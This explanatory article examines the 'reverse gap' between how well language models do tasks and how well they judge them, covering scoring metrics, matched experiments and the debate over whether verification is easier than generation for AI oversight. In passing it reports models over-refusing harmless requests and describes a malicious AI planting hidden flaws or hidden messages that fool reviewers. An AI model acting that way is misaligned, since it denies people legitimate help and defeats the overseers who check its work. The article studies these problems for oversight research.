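# When AI systems act well but judge badly: the reverse gap between behaviour and evaluation

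## What the reverse gap is and how it is measured

Developers use large language models both to do work, such as answering questions or writing programs, and to grade or review the results. Often the same model does both. A model that can produce a right answer can also recognise one much of the time, but researchers have found models that do a task well and then misjudge the result. These misjudgements matter wherever a system relies on a model to check its own output or another model's.

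*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) gives an example from a test on trivia questions. GPT-4, one of the most capable models at the time, was asked where in England the actor Nigel Hawthorne was born, and it correctly answered Coventry. When it was then given the same question with the answer Coventry and asked to judge it, GPT-4 marked the answer incorrect. The paper also shows the opposite case. Asked which two musical notes have no flats, GPT-4 answered B and E, but the reference answer is C and F. As a judge, it correctly marked B and E wrong.

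Single cases like these prove little, since any model makes occasional mistakes. A gap is the difference, over many items, between a model's success rate at doing a task and its success rate at judging attempts at that task. It is a *reverse gap* when the model does the task better than it judges attempts, and a *forward gap* when it is better at judging.

Many researchers call the forward gap the "generation-verification gap". Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured one by asking OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When asked whether a proposed score was correct, GPT 5.4 accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. So if two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model is asked about each answer, it will accept only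 the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest it will accept both or neither.

A *model judge* is a language model that grades, compares or approves outputs, either its own or another model's. A *verifier* only checks whether a solution is correct, and can be a language model or another kind of program, such as one that runs code against a set of tests. A *moderation classifier* labels prompts or responses as allowed or not, usually so that a system can block the disallowed ones. *Over-refusal* means refusing or blocking a harmless request.

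### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "false positive"

A judge that must accept or reject each output can make two kinds of error. Rejecting a good output is a *false rejection*, and accepting a bad one is a *false acceptance*. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and then judges its own 100 answers as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right answers | 72 | 18 (false rejections) |
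| 10 wrong answers | 4 (false acceptances) | 6 |

Plain names are clearer here because the standard terms, "false positive" and "false negative", switch meaning between fields. Researchers who study verifiers usually treat a correct solution as the positive case. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "false positive" for a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "false negative" for a valid solution that the verifier rejects.

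In moderation, the positive case is harmful content, because that is what the classifier is meant to detect. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a lower false-positive rate means that the classifier labels fewer harmless prompts as unsafe. A false positive is therefore a false rejection on a moderation benchmark but a false acceptance on a maths benchmark. Readers who assume the term means the same thing in both fields will mistake lenient judges for strict ones.

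Some scores also depend on which class is treated as positive, as *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out. One is F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of real positives it finds). For the judge in the table, the same verdicts give an F1 of 87% if right answers are the positive class and 35% if wrong answers are.

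### Scoring the judge

The judge in the table gives 78 correct verdicts out of 100 (72 plus 6). The same model scored 90% as an answerer, so by the simplest comparison it has a reverse gap of 12 points. It also does worse than a judge that approves every answer without reading it, which would score 90%.

The two 90s match because, when a model judges its own answers, approving every answer is correct exactly as often as the model was. A reverse gap in raw accuracy on a model's own answers therefore means that the judge is less accurate than blanket approval, which is harder to beat the better the model answers. Davidson and colleagues account for this by subtracting from the judge's accuracy the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. With 10% wrong candidates, a verifier has to exceed 90% before they count it as useful. By that standard, the judge in the table scores minus 12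 points.

The *base rate* is the share of bad outputs among everything a judge sees, and it can vary widely. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge their own maths answers. Such answers tend to be mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, so Chen and colleagues gave the judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Hardly any candidate solutions to open research problems are valid, and Nie and colleagues note that a verifier can therefore reach high accuracy by rejecting all of them.

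*Balanced accuracy* takes the base rate out. Write *a* for the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and *b* for the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Then

balanced accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) / 2

In the example, *a* is 72/90, or 80%, and *b* is 4/10, or 40%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 70%. Either approving everything or rejecting everything would give 50%.

Collot and colleagues argue that balanced accuracy should be the main score for choosing a model judge. They base this on Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing that equals *a* − *b*, here 0.4. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. J measures how much of a real difference between two models' error rates appears in the judge's rejection rates. The judge in the table rejects 24 answers out of 100 from a model that gets 10 wrong. With the same *a* and *b*, it would reject 28 out of 100 from a model that gets 20 wrong,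 so a true difference of ten points shows up as four. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases of choosing one of three judges to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1.

Balanced accuracy still starts from 50%, whereas a model that guesses at open questions starts from roughly zero, and this flatters the judging role. The usual remedy is to correct for chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the formula

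corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is 1/2 for a yes-or-no verdict and 1/K for a choice among K options. Zero now means guessing, one means perfect, and a negative score is worse than guessing. A balanced accuracy of 70% becomes 0.4, which is J again, while 70% on four-option questions becomes 0.6. On the basketball scores, GPT 5.4's balanced accuracy of 84% shrinks to 0.68. That is still above the 0.50 it managed as an answerer, so the forward gap survives, at about half its apparent width.

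Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa instead correct for chance by estimating it from how often each party uses each label. Collot and colleagues object that this makes little sense when the true labels are known, and that it makes the score depend on the base rate again. The example supports the second objection, since kappa is about 0.25 for the judge in the table but 0.40 for a judge with the same *a* and *b* on an even mix of right and wrong answers. Using a fixed guessing rate avoids this dependence on the base rate.

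None of these scores tells a developer what happens when the judge works as a filter. For that, Lu and colleagues introduced *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = share of accepted outputs that are correct − share of all outputs that are correct

The judge in the table accepts 76 answers, of which 72 (94.7%) are right, a gain of 4.7 points out of a possible 10. Lu and colleagues had in mind a system in which one model keeps producing solutions until a verifier accepts one. They tried this with 144 pairings of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The gain computed from a single round of judging predicted the real improvement, more tightly at ten attempts than at three.

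A little algebra ties the gain to J. If *p* is the share of all outputs that are correct, then

verifier gain = p × (1 − p) × (a − b) / (share of outputs accepted)

The gain is positive whenever the judge accepts good outputs at a higher rate than bad ones, whatever the base rate, provided there are some of each. So a model can judge worse than it answers, and less accurately than a rule that accepts everything, yet still raise the share of good outputs among those it accepts.

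To achieve this improvement, the judge in the table throws away 18 right answers while catching six wrong ones. This hardly matters if another attempt costs a fraction of a cent, but it matters a great deal in the setting that Nie and colleagues study, where good solutions are rare and a human expert has to read everything that passes. If only one candidate in 100 is valid, an expert without a judge reads 100 candidates for every valid one. With the judge from the table, the expert reads about 50 for every valid one that gets through, but never sees a fifth of the valid solutions. Nie and colleagues would not accept that loss, because they first cap the rate of false rejections, at 5% for instance, and only then look for the verifier that rejects the most bad candidates.

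All of this treats a verdict as a simple yes or no. Many judges also state how confident they are, and their *calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right.

### What counts as evidence

The strongest evidence for a reverse gap comes from a *matched comparison*, in which the same model is tested on the same items as both doer and judge. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) ran one with GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 800 maths problems. Each model solved the problem and, in a separate task, looked for the earliest wrong step in a solution that came with the benchmark. The researchers can therefore sort the items by whether the model succeeded only at solving, only at assessing, at both or at neither.

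The two scores should also be of the same kind, even when they cover the same items. Zhang and colleagues define their gap as accuracy on final answers minus an F1 score for locating the first error. Their F1 averages the scores on flawed and flawless solutions, and a low score on either pulls it down. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, the easier set of problems, the gap is 94.9% minus 8.9%, or 86 points. But naming the exact step is a far stricter requirement than getting a number right. In one solution that computed tan 315°, GPT-4 identified the same mistake as the human annotator but got no credit because it placed the mistake at step 3 instead of step 2.

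On MATH, the harder set, the choice of score even changes the direction of the gap. GPT-4 solved 29.8% of the problems and assessed 34.5% of the solutions correctly, which looks like a forward gap. If its F1 of 17.5% is used instead of the 34.5%, there is a reverse gap of about 12 points.

A matched comparison also requires knowing the correct answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models each produce an output with some required property, then asked each model whether its own output had it. Google's Gemini 2.5, for example, offered the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as a case with certain attributes, and on review denied that it had them all. One of the two replies must be mistaken, but the test doesn't show which, so it measures only consistency. If the example was a poor one, then rejecting it was good judgment and there is no reverse gap.

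Results can also depend on whose work the model is judging, so a result for one pairing of judge and solver may not hold for another. Lu and colleagues distinguish between a model judging its own solutions, a sibling model's and an unrelated model's. They found that models that solve problems well are more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their siblings.

Weaker evidence comes from comparing how well a model does a task with how well it judges different items of the same kind, typically another model's outputs. Chen and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to solve maths problems and then had them judge a different model's solutions. The mid-sized model's judging accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.2%, while the largest model's rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. This is decent evidence that skill in solving does not reliably carry over to judging. It does not show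 how large the gap is, because the solutions may be harder than the problems the model solves, or more confusingly written.

Judge errors on their own are the weakest grade of evidence for a reverse gap. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave a range of models an even mix of harmless and harmful items and asked which to flag. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, failed to flag 54% of the harmful ones. Those error rates are too high for a moderator, but they do not show that either model could have done the task itself. Llama might refuse the same harmless prompts if a user sent them, in which case its behaviour and judgment would agree and both would be wrong. Some of the items, such as statements about an ethnic or religious group, also contain no task for a model to do.

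## Why judging was expected to be easier, and where the argument fails

Solving a sudoku takes time, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or so. Many AI researchers expected language models to follow the same pattern and be better at judging than at acting. Some based plans for supervising advanced AI on that expectation, so it matters which parts of the reasoning are sound.

### The case for easier judging

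The best-known argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can settle in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, factoring the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, as Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though no one has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but no quick general method for finding them.

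In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, extended the point beyond mathematics. He argued that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge work in far less time than it takes to do.

Leike's most specific evidence is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Much of that agreement could be chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The committees could also agree on a wrong decision.

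Another argument comes from psychology, which has long distinguished recalling a name from picking it out of a list. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar difference in language models. They add that learning to tell right answers from wrong ones is generally easier than learning to produce right answers. A verdict is also a choice between two words, whereas a long answer can go wrong at every step. A model that makes an error once in 100 steps will finish a 50-step answer without an error only about 60% of the time.

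In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at a human level, and then have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. People would mostly evaluate research instead of doing it, which saves effort only if evaluating is easier.

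Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes how this could extend to work that people cannot evaluate alone. People would first train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided, then use its help to judge harder tasks and train a better assistant, repeating the process as tasks get harder. For instance, one model might write a large program while another points out possible bugs, each of which a person can confirm. Leike concedes that it is hard to know when a task has become too difficult to trust the assistant, and that the method would not work well where evaluation isn't easier than generation. Leike also argues that if alignment research were such a task, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, which is a reason to hope that evaluation is easier but not evidence that it is.

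The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. When solutions are easy to verify, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and receives a reward for good ones. The ideal task has an agreed right answer and a check that is fast, reliable, easy to run on many solutions at once, and able to rank them by quality.

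In this kind of training, a program or an answer key often checks the model's answers. The model practises producing right answers but not judging them, so easy verification could itself create a reverse gap. This is an inference, not something Wei argues, but it fits the result for the mid-sized Qwen2.5 model, whose judging accuracy fell after it was trained to solve maths problems.

### Wentworth's objections and the replies

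John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the argument from NP is nearly circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth writes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the argument shows only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is easy, since one that prints a word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program stops.

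Several readers replied that this compares unlike tasks, because the writer needs only one program, while the checker must handle all of them. One gave the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do it by making the pile twelve inches tall, but most attempts to measure a pile of 6.0000001 inches could not confirm that it is tall enough. However, a customer who receives the borderline pile can ask for a taller one, just as a customer can send back any program that does not obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does.

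The reply works for customers who can set terms, but many model judges can't. A moderation classifier has to rule on whatever people post, and a code reviewer that returns everything it finds unclear will wrongly reject a lot of code. Another commenter pointed out that asking again is a weak defence against someone who is looking for work that will fool the checker. Leike similarly concedes that a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and that a reviewer who did not know of this trick would miss it.

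Wentworth later took the objection further in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), arguing that most household goods have flaws that buyers do not notice because they do not know what to look for. A badly placed desk and screen cause a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never make the connection. Someone who delegates alignment research to AI would have the same trouble. Critics answered that checking whether a chair is comfortable by sitting in it is still easier than building one. Wentworth replied that a single property can block delegation if it is both essential and hard to check.

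Wentworth asks whether judging is good enough, while the critics ask whether it is easier than doing, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time and judges it correctly 60% of the time has a forward gap but is a poor judge. A model that succeeds 99% of the time and judges correctly 95% of the time has a reverse gap but may still be a useful judge.

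### Most work comes without a certificate

Solutions to NP problems are easy to check because they come with a certificate, meaning evidence that can be verified quickly. A finished sudoku is its own certificate, but an essay or a piece of medical advice has no equivalent. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, while finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

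Code is a mixed case. A single input on which a program fails proves the program wrong, and anyone who can run it can check this, but showing that it works on every input usually takes far more work. Complexity theorists call a problem co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. One of Wentworth's commenters suggests that checking a plan for hidden messages is closer to co-NP than to NP, since someone can prove that a message is there by pointing to it, but the plan alone does not prove that there is none.

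Commenters disagree about how much this matters for oversight. One argues that people only need to be able to confirm flaws, because AI assistants can find them. This commenter found that laypeople could recognise the tricks in entries to deceptive C coding contests fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another replies that people could keep fixing flaws without ever having grounds to trust the assistant when it reports no more. A judge that finds nothing wrong must then either approve the work on that basis or reject it on suspicion.

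Leike accepts the second kind of error in some cases. Suppose a model writes code that depends on a certain number being prime, and the model has a reliable hunch that the number is prime but can offer no evidence. Leike would reject the code, even though it may be correct.

People can also make certificates in advance, such as Wei's examples of an answer key for a maths competition and test cases for a programming problem. These help so much that judging with them is effectively a different task, so a forward gap measured with an answer key is no evidence that the model can judge without one.

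Even for problems in NP, a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle how language models behave. The proof would be about how much time any general method needs on the hardest cases as they grow larger, whereas a reverse gap is a difference between one model's error rates on particular questions. Many everyday tasks also fall outside the theory. A commenter on Wentworth's later post gives the example of choosing the best fridge for someone, where no one can write down an exact test for "best".

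### A judge has to follow someone else's route

A person writing a program can use methods they know well, but a reviewer has to follow whatever methods the writer chose. A commenter on Wentworth's first post describes this problem with HTML, the code that web pages are made of. It is easy to write harmless HTML but hard to check that a stranger's HTML is harmless, so many sites let users write only in a simpler format.

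Wei thinks that understanding someone else's data-processing code and verifying that it works can take as long as writing it. Leike suggests that when code may be malicious and a reviewer doesn't dare run it, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

These arguments are about human reviewers, and no theorem shows that they apply to models. If they do, a model judge should wrongly reject correct solutions more often when they use an unusual method. It should also find its own solutions easier to follow than those from other sources, but it would not necessarily judge them better, since a familiar mistake can look right.

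### One safe action and a whole boundary

Most requests have many acceptable replies, and a model needs to find only one of them. Suppose that a model recognises some acceptable replies to a request and is unsure about all others. If it always gives one of the replies it recognises, its success rate is 100%. If it then judges other replies by accepting those it recognises and rejecting the rest, it will never accept a bad reply but may reject many good ones. If it recognises a tenth of the good replies it judges, its balanced accuracy is 55%.

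The arithmetic is certain, but the idea that models might work this way is an inference. A model could instead accept whatever it does not recognise as bad, and its errors would then be false acceptances.

Being able to refuse makes the doer's task easier still. On a test that counts only harmful replies, a model that refuses every request gets full marks, even if it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A judge that rejects everything gets a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Tests that also penalise over-refusal remove the doer's advantage.

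A judge does not need the whole boundary for every verdict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models lists of 15 words and rules such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged words one at a time or wrote out all the words that fit. From the smallest model to the largest, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for writing the list. Deciding one case was clearly easier than setting out the whole boundary. But a doer only has to name one word that fits, and the experiment did not include that task.

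The same models did best when they wrote the rule as a short program, with an F1 of about 0.99. They could evidently express the rule but still made mistakes when applying it to one word at a time. The rule was already in the prompt, which made the programming easy.

Programming problems described in ordinary prose gave a different result. Models that judged individual solutions with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. The tests imposed requirements that the problems did not state. A developer who uses such tests as the verifier will reject most correct programs, including many that the model would have recognised as correct if shown them directly.

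### Solving the problem again

If a question has only one right answer, a model that can answer it can also judge a candidate answer. It can solve the question again and accept the candidate only if the two answers match. Whenever the model's own answer is right, its verdict will be right too, so its accuracy as a judge is at least as high as its accuracy as a solver, whatever share of the candidates is correct. This assumes that the model solves the question as well as it did before and compares the answers correctly.

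One of Wentworth's commenters makes this point more generally. For any fixed yes-or-no problem, a checker can ignore the proof it receives and solve the problem itself, so in principle checking never has to be harder than solving.

Correcting for chance changes little. Suppose the model solves a share *s* of the questions and judges each candidate answer by whether it matches its own. If a test pairs each question with one right candidate and one wrong one, the share of right candidates it accepts, *a*, equals *s*. The share of wrong candidates it accepts, *b*, is close to zero when there are many possible wrong answers, because the model has rarely made the same mistake. Youden's J (*a* − *b*) is then close to *s*, so there is almost no gap between solving and judging in either direction.

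If GPT 5.4 had judged the basketball scores only by recalling and comparing, its J would have been about 0.5. Its actual J was 0.68, so it must have recognised some scores that it could not recall.

A reverse gap in raw accuracy on single-answer questions needs a different explanation. The model could judge adequately by answering the question again, but it doesn't do this, or does it badly. When GPT-4 said that Nigel Hawthorne was born in Coventry and then rejected Coventry, answering again would probably have prevented the error. The prompt may ask for an immediate verdict and leave no room for working, or a wrong candidate answer may mislead the model. The shortness of a verdict, which was supposed to be an advantage, can then become a handicap. In Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers, "correct" is quick to write, but checking the sum takes as much work as doing it.

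Solving the problem again is a much less reliable check when a model judges its own answers. If the model repeats all its mistakes, it will approve every answer, and its balanced accuracy will be 50%. The method also fails on tasks with many good answers, because a good essay can differ completely from the one the judge writes.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic tasks

Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into three classes. Factual tasks involve recalling or recognising information, computational tasks involve working something out, and aesthetic tasks involve quality that is hard to measure objectively, such as good prose. Whether generation or verification is expected to be easier varies even within a class.

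| Task | Expected gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model has seldom seen | Forward | Recognition needs less exposure than recall, as Davidson and colleagues argue and find |
| Facts the model knows well | Little or none | Inference: the model can recall the answer and compare |
| Problems with a certificate or good tests | Forward | Argued from P ≠ NP, which is unproved |
| Final answers without a key | None or forward | Follows from solving again, if the model does so reliably |
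| Proofs and code without a quick check | Either direction | Inference: the judge must follow an unfamiliar route |
| Choosing the better of two stories | Forward | Argued and tested by Motwani and colleagues |
| Deciding whether one story is good enough | Unclear | Inference: the judge also needs a standard |

The factual predictions depend on which wrong answers the judge is given. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London", so a test with silly alternatives exaggerates the forward gap. When they trained models on invented facts, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them.

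Davidson and colleagues write that for many computational problems, finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. For problems in NP, this has been conjectured but not proved.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested the aesthetic case with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the overall winner. As judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the chosen stories beat single drafts more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the 8B model.

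Motwani and colleagues count this as a generation-verification gap because the selected story is better, on average, than a single draft. This is a much weaker requirement than judging better than one writes. Any judge that slightly favours good drafts over bad ones will meet it, even one with a reverse gap. The result supports using models to choose among drafts, but it does not show whether they can reliably tell if a given draft is good.

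In their training experiments, they rewarded Qwen3-4B for its scores on a fixed set of criteria. The scores kept rising, but the trained model's win rate against the original levelled off at around 55% to 65%. When they compared stories in pairs and introduced the criteria gradually, the win rate rose to about 75%. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to those from the original model 70.5% of the time. So an imperfect judge can still be useful for training, but a judge that does well on ordinary work may do worse on work from a model trained to score well with it.

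Safety judgments do not belong clearly to any of the three classes. No certificate proves that a reply is harmless, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable usually depends on a policy whose application to some cases is disputed. A model writing a reply can stay well away from that line, or refuse, while a moderation classifier has to rule on whatever it receives. If the arguments above are right, a reverse gap is more likely on safety judgments than on factual questions, and when the judge treats anything unfamiliar as unsafe, its errors should be mainly false rejections.

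## Experiments in which one model answers and then judges

The most direct way to test these predictions is to have one model both answer and judge. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt in *The Generative AI Paradox*, which also gave the idea its name. They started from the puzzle that models could in seconds produce text and images that would challenge an expert, yet made mistakes few people would make.

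### The generative AI paradox

West and colleagues proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, because their training rewards them directly for reproducing such work. In people, a basic understanding almost always comes first. Write *g* for how well someone generates work on a task and *u* for how well they understand such work. The hypothesis is then

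if *g*(human) = *g*(model), then *u*(human) − *u*(model) > ε

where ε is a margin large enough to matter. In words, a person who produces work as good as the model's should understand that kind of work noticeably better than the model does.

Two tests measured understanding. In the *selective* test, a model picks the correct response to a task from a list of candidates. In the *interrogative* test, it answers questions about something it has just written.

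The selective test ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and logical inference. Crowd workers rated the models' responses and the human-written ones that came with the datasets, and other workers did the selection task. At least one model beat people at producing responses but trailed them at selecting on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on seven.

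GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of a news article depended heavily on what the wrong options were. It was always correct when they were about something else, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate in both cases.

In the interrogative test, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house and spend years "sketching designs". When asked about the story, it answered that the friends had sketched only one design. Across the language tasks, human readers answered such questions more accurately than the model that had written the text. West and colleagues assumed that people would do at least as well on their own writing, but did not test this.

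These results compare models with people, so they do not establish a reverse gap. A model that produces good responses 90% of the time and selects correctly 92% of the time has a small forward gap, but it would still support the hypothesis if people scored 85% and 97%. The image experiments show a similar pattern. The models that selected images were less accurate than people, which West and colleagues count as support, but more accurate than the image generator, Midjourney. Midjourney was also a different system from the models that selected the images.

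The two language scores also differ in strictness. A dialogue has many acceptable next lines, and a model gets credit for writing any of them, but when it selects a line, only the listed answer counts. The results are good evidence that the models of 2023 had a different mix of strengths from people, but weak evidence that any of them judged worse than it performed.

### Trivia questions, answered and then graded

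Oh and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, which is also the source of the Nigel Hawthorne example. In December 2023 they gave 905 questions from the TriviaQA dataset to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, and graded the answers by hand. Each model then judged the answers of the other two and of Vicuna-13B, a small open model that got 46% of the questions right.

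| Judge | Own answers correct | Accuracy on the two stronger models' answers | Accuracy on Vicuna's answers | Average as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 78% and 77% | 33% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% and 87% | 64% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 79% and 79% | 52% | 70% |

GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and averaged 80% as a judge. Almost all of the drop comes from grading Vicuna's answers, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. Vicuna often replied with a list of multiple-choice options or invented further questions. GPT-4 marked one list "incorrect" even though it included the right name, and answered "I don't know" about another. To grade such replies, a judge has to decide what counts as an answer, which has little to do with knowing trivia.

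A fairer test of the judges is how they did on questions they had answered correctly themselves. Oh and colleagues write that all three were 80–90% accurate on these questions, but the counts they publish give 76–79%:

| Judge | Verdicts | Errors | False rejections | False acceptances | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,912 | 449 (23.5%) | 228 of 1,589 right answers | 221 of 323 wrong answers | 59% |
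| GPT-4 | 2,236 | 474 (21.2%) | 356 of 1,658 | 118 of 578 | 79% |
| PaLM-2 | 1,913 | 412 (21.5%) | 150 of 1,600 | 262 of 313 | 53% |

The F1 scores in the same table, 0.85 to 0.88, do fall in the stated range. But F1 doesn't count correct rejections of wrong answers, so a judge that approves nearly everything can still score well. PaLM-2 approved nearly everything, including 84% of the wrong answers to questions it had solved, and its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing. Its figures call for some caution because the table lists 1,913 verdicts, while three other models' answers to the roughly 600 questions PaLM-2 solved could supply only about 1,800.

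GPT-4 was a much better judge, but it still misjudged about a fifth of the right answers and about a fifth of the wrong ones. So it wasn't reliably solving each question again and comparing the answers, which would have brought its accuracy close to 100%. When GPT-4 graded its own answers to questions it had solved, it failed to label about 7.7% of them "correct". GPT-3.5 failed to do so for 18%, mostly because it replied "I don't know".

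GPT-4 also showed the opposite pattern, accepting 35 of 45 correct answers from another model to questions it had itself got wrong. Oh and colleagues call this unfaithful because the verdict contradicts the model's own answer, but GPT-4 might equally have recognised correct answers it could not recall. PaLM-2 accepted 296 of 332 correct answers to questions it had got wrong, which leniency alone is enough to explain.

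These results come from one kind of task and from models that developers have long since replaced. They show that a model could answer a question correctly and still fail to use that answer when judging. They don't show how often newer models do this.

### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

Around the same time, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) treated the problem as one of consistency in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. In their opening example, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

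Li and colleagues tested whether models agree with their own answers. If they had only asked a model whether its answer was right, one that always said "correct" would have got full marks. So they sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, or had it choose between two options in random order, which makes chance agreement 50%. GPT-4 agreed with itself 76% of the time on average across the tasks they gave it, ranging from 95% on factual questions to 52% on a task that asked it to write in the voice of an assigned persona.

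A model's judgment can also disagree with its answer because the judgment is right and the answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model is told to write as an advocate of gun control but writes that the right to bear arms is critical. As a judge, it attributes the text to a supporter of gun rights. The score counts this as inconsistent, although the only mistake was in the writing.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an open model, Alpaca-30B, on the cases where its verdict agreed with its answer, using no human labels. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its verdicts improved, so agreement was at least a useful sign of correctness in that setting.

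In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can pick the best of its own attempts. They had each model write several answers to a question and choose one, then compared its choice with an answer drawn at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 experiments, covering maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, choosing gave no statistically significant advantage.

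Letting a model choose among its own answers sometimes lowered its accuracy. LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, scored 37.1% on trivia with a random answer and 20.2% with the one it chose. For the larger LLaMA-3 70B, choosing added about one percentage point on both maths and trivia. Models in the FLAN family, which had a different training objective, did not show the pattern.

A small advantage doesn't prove that a judge is poor, because choosing can help only when a model's attempts include both right and wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues deliberately sampled high-probability answers, which limits the variety. A difference near zero doesn't show a reverse gap either, since a random choice would also give zero. The test does show that these models could not reliably improve their work by reviewing it. This is not true of every task, since Qwen3 models later picked the better of their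 own stories.

### Twelve tests on ten newer models

In a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig measured consistency in a more recent group of models: four OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large.

Each test starts with a question from one of five benchmarks, which cover general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. The model names the concept behind the question in up to three words, such as "Bayes' rule". On multiple-choice benchmarks, Mancoridis and Hitzig drop the item if the model answers the question incorrectly. The model then writes something that depends on the concept, and in a separate prompt it evaluates what it wrote. The researchers collected 3,951 such instances covering 491 concepts.

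The twelve tests fall into three families. In the two *multiple-choice* tests, a model rewrites a question so that a different option becomes correct, then solves the new version. For instance, it might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" and add "none of the above" as the right answer. In the four *rationale* tests, it writes an answer with a sound, flawed or incomplete explanation, then says whether the explanation has that quality. The six *ontological* tests cover examples and properties of the concept.

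The ten tests in the last two families all end in a yes-or-no verdict. Their chance-corrected scores, averaged over the ten models, are as follows:

| What the model had to write and then recognise | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Right answer, sound explanation | 0.66 |
| Right answer, flawed explanation | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, flawed explanation | 0.79 |
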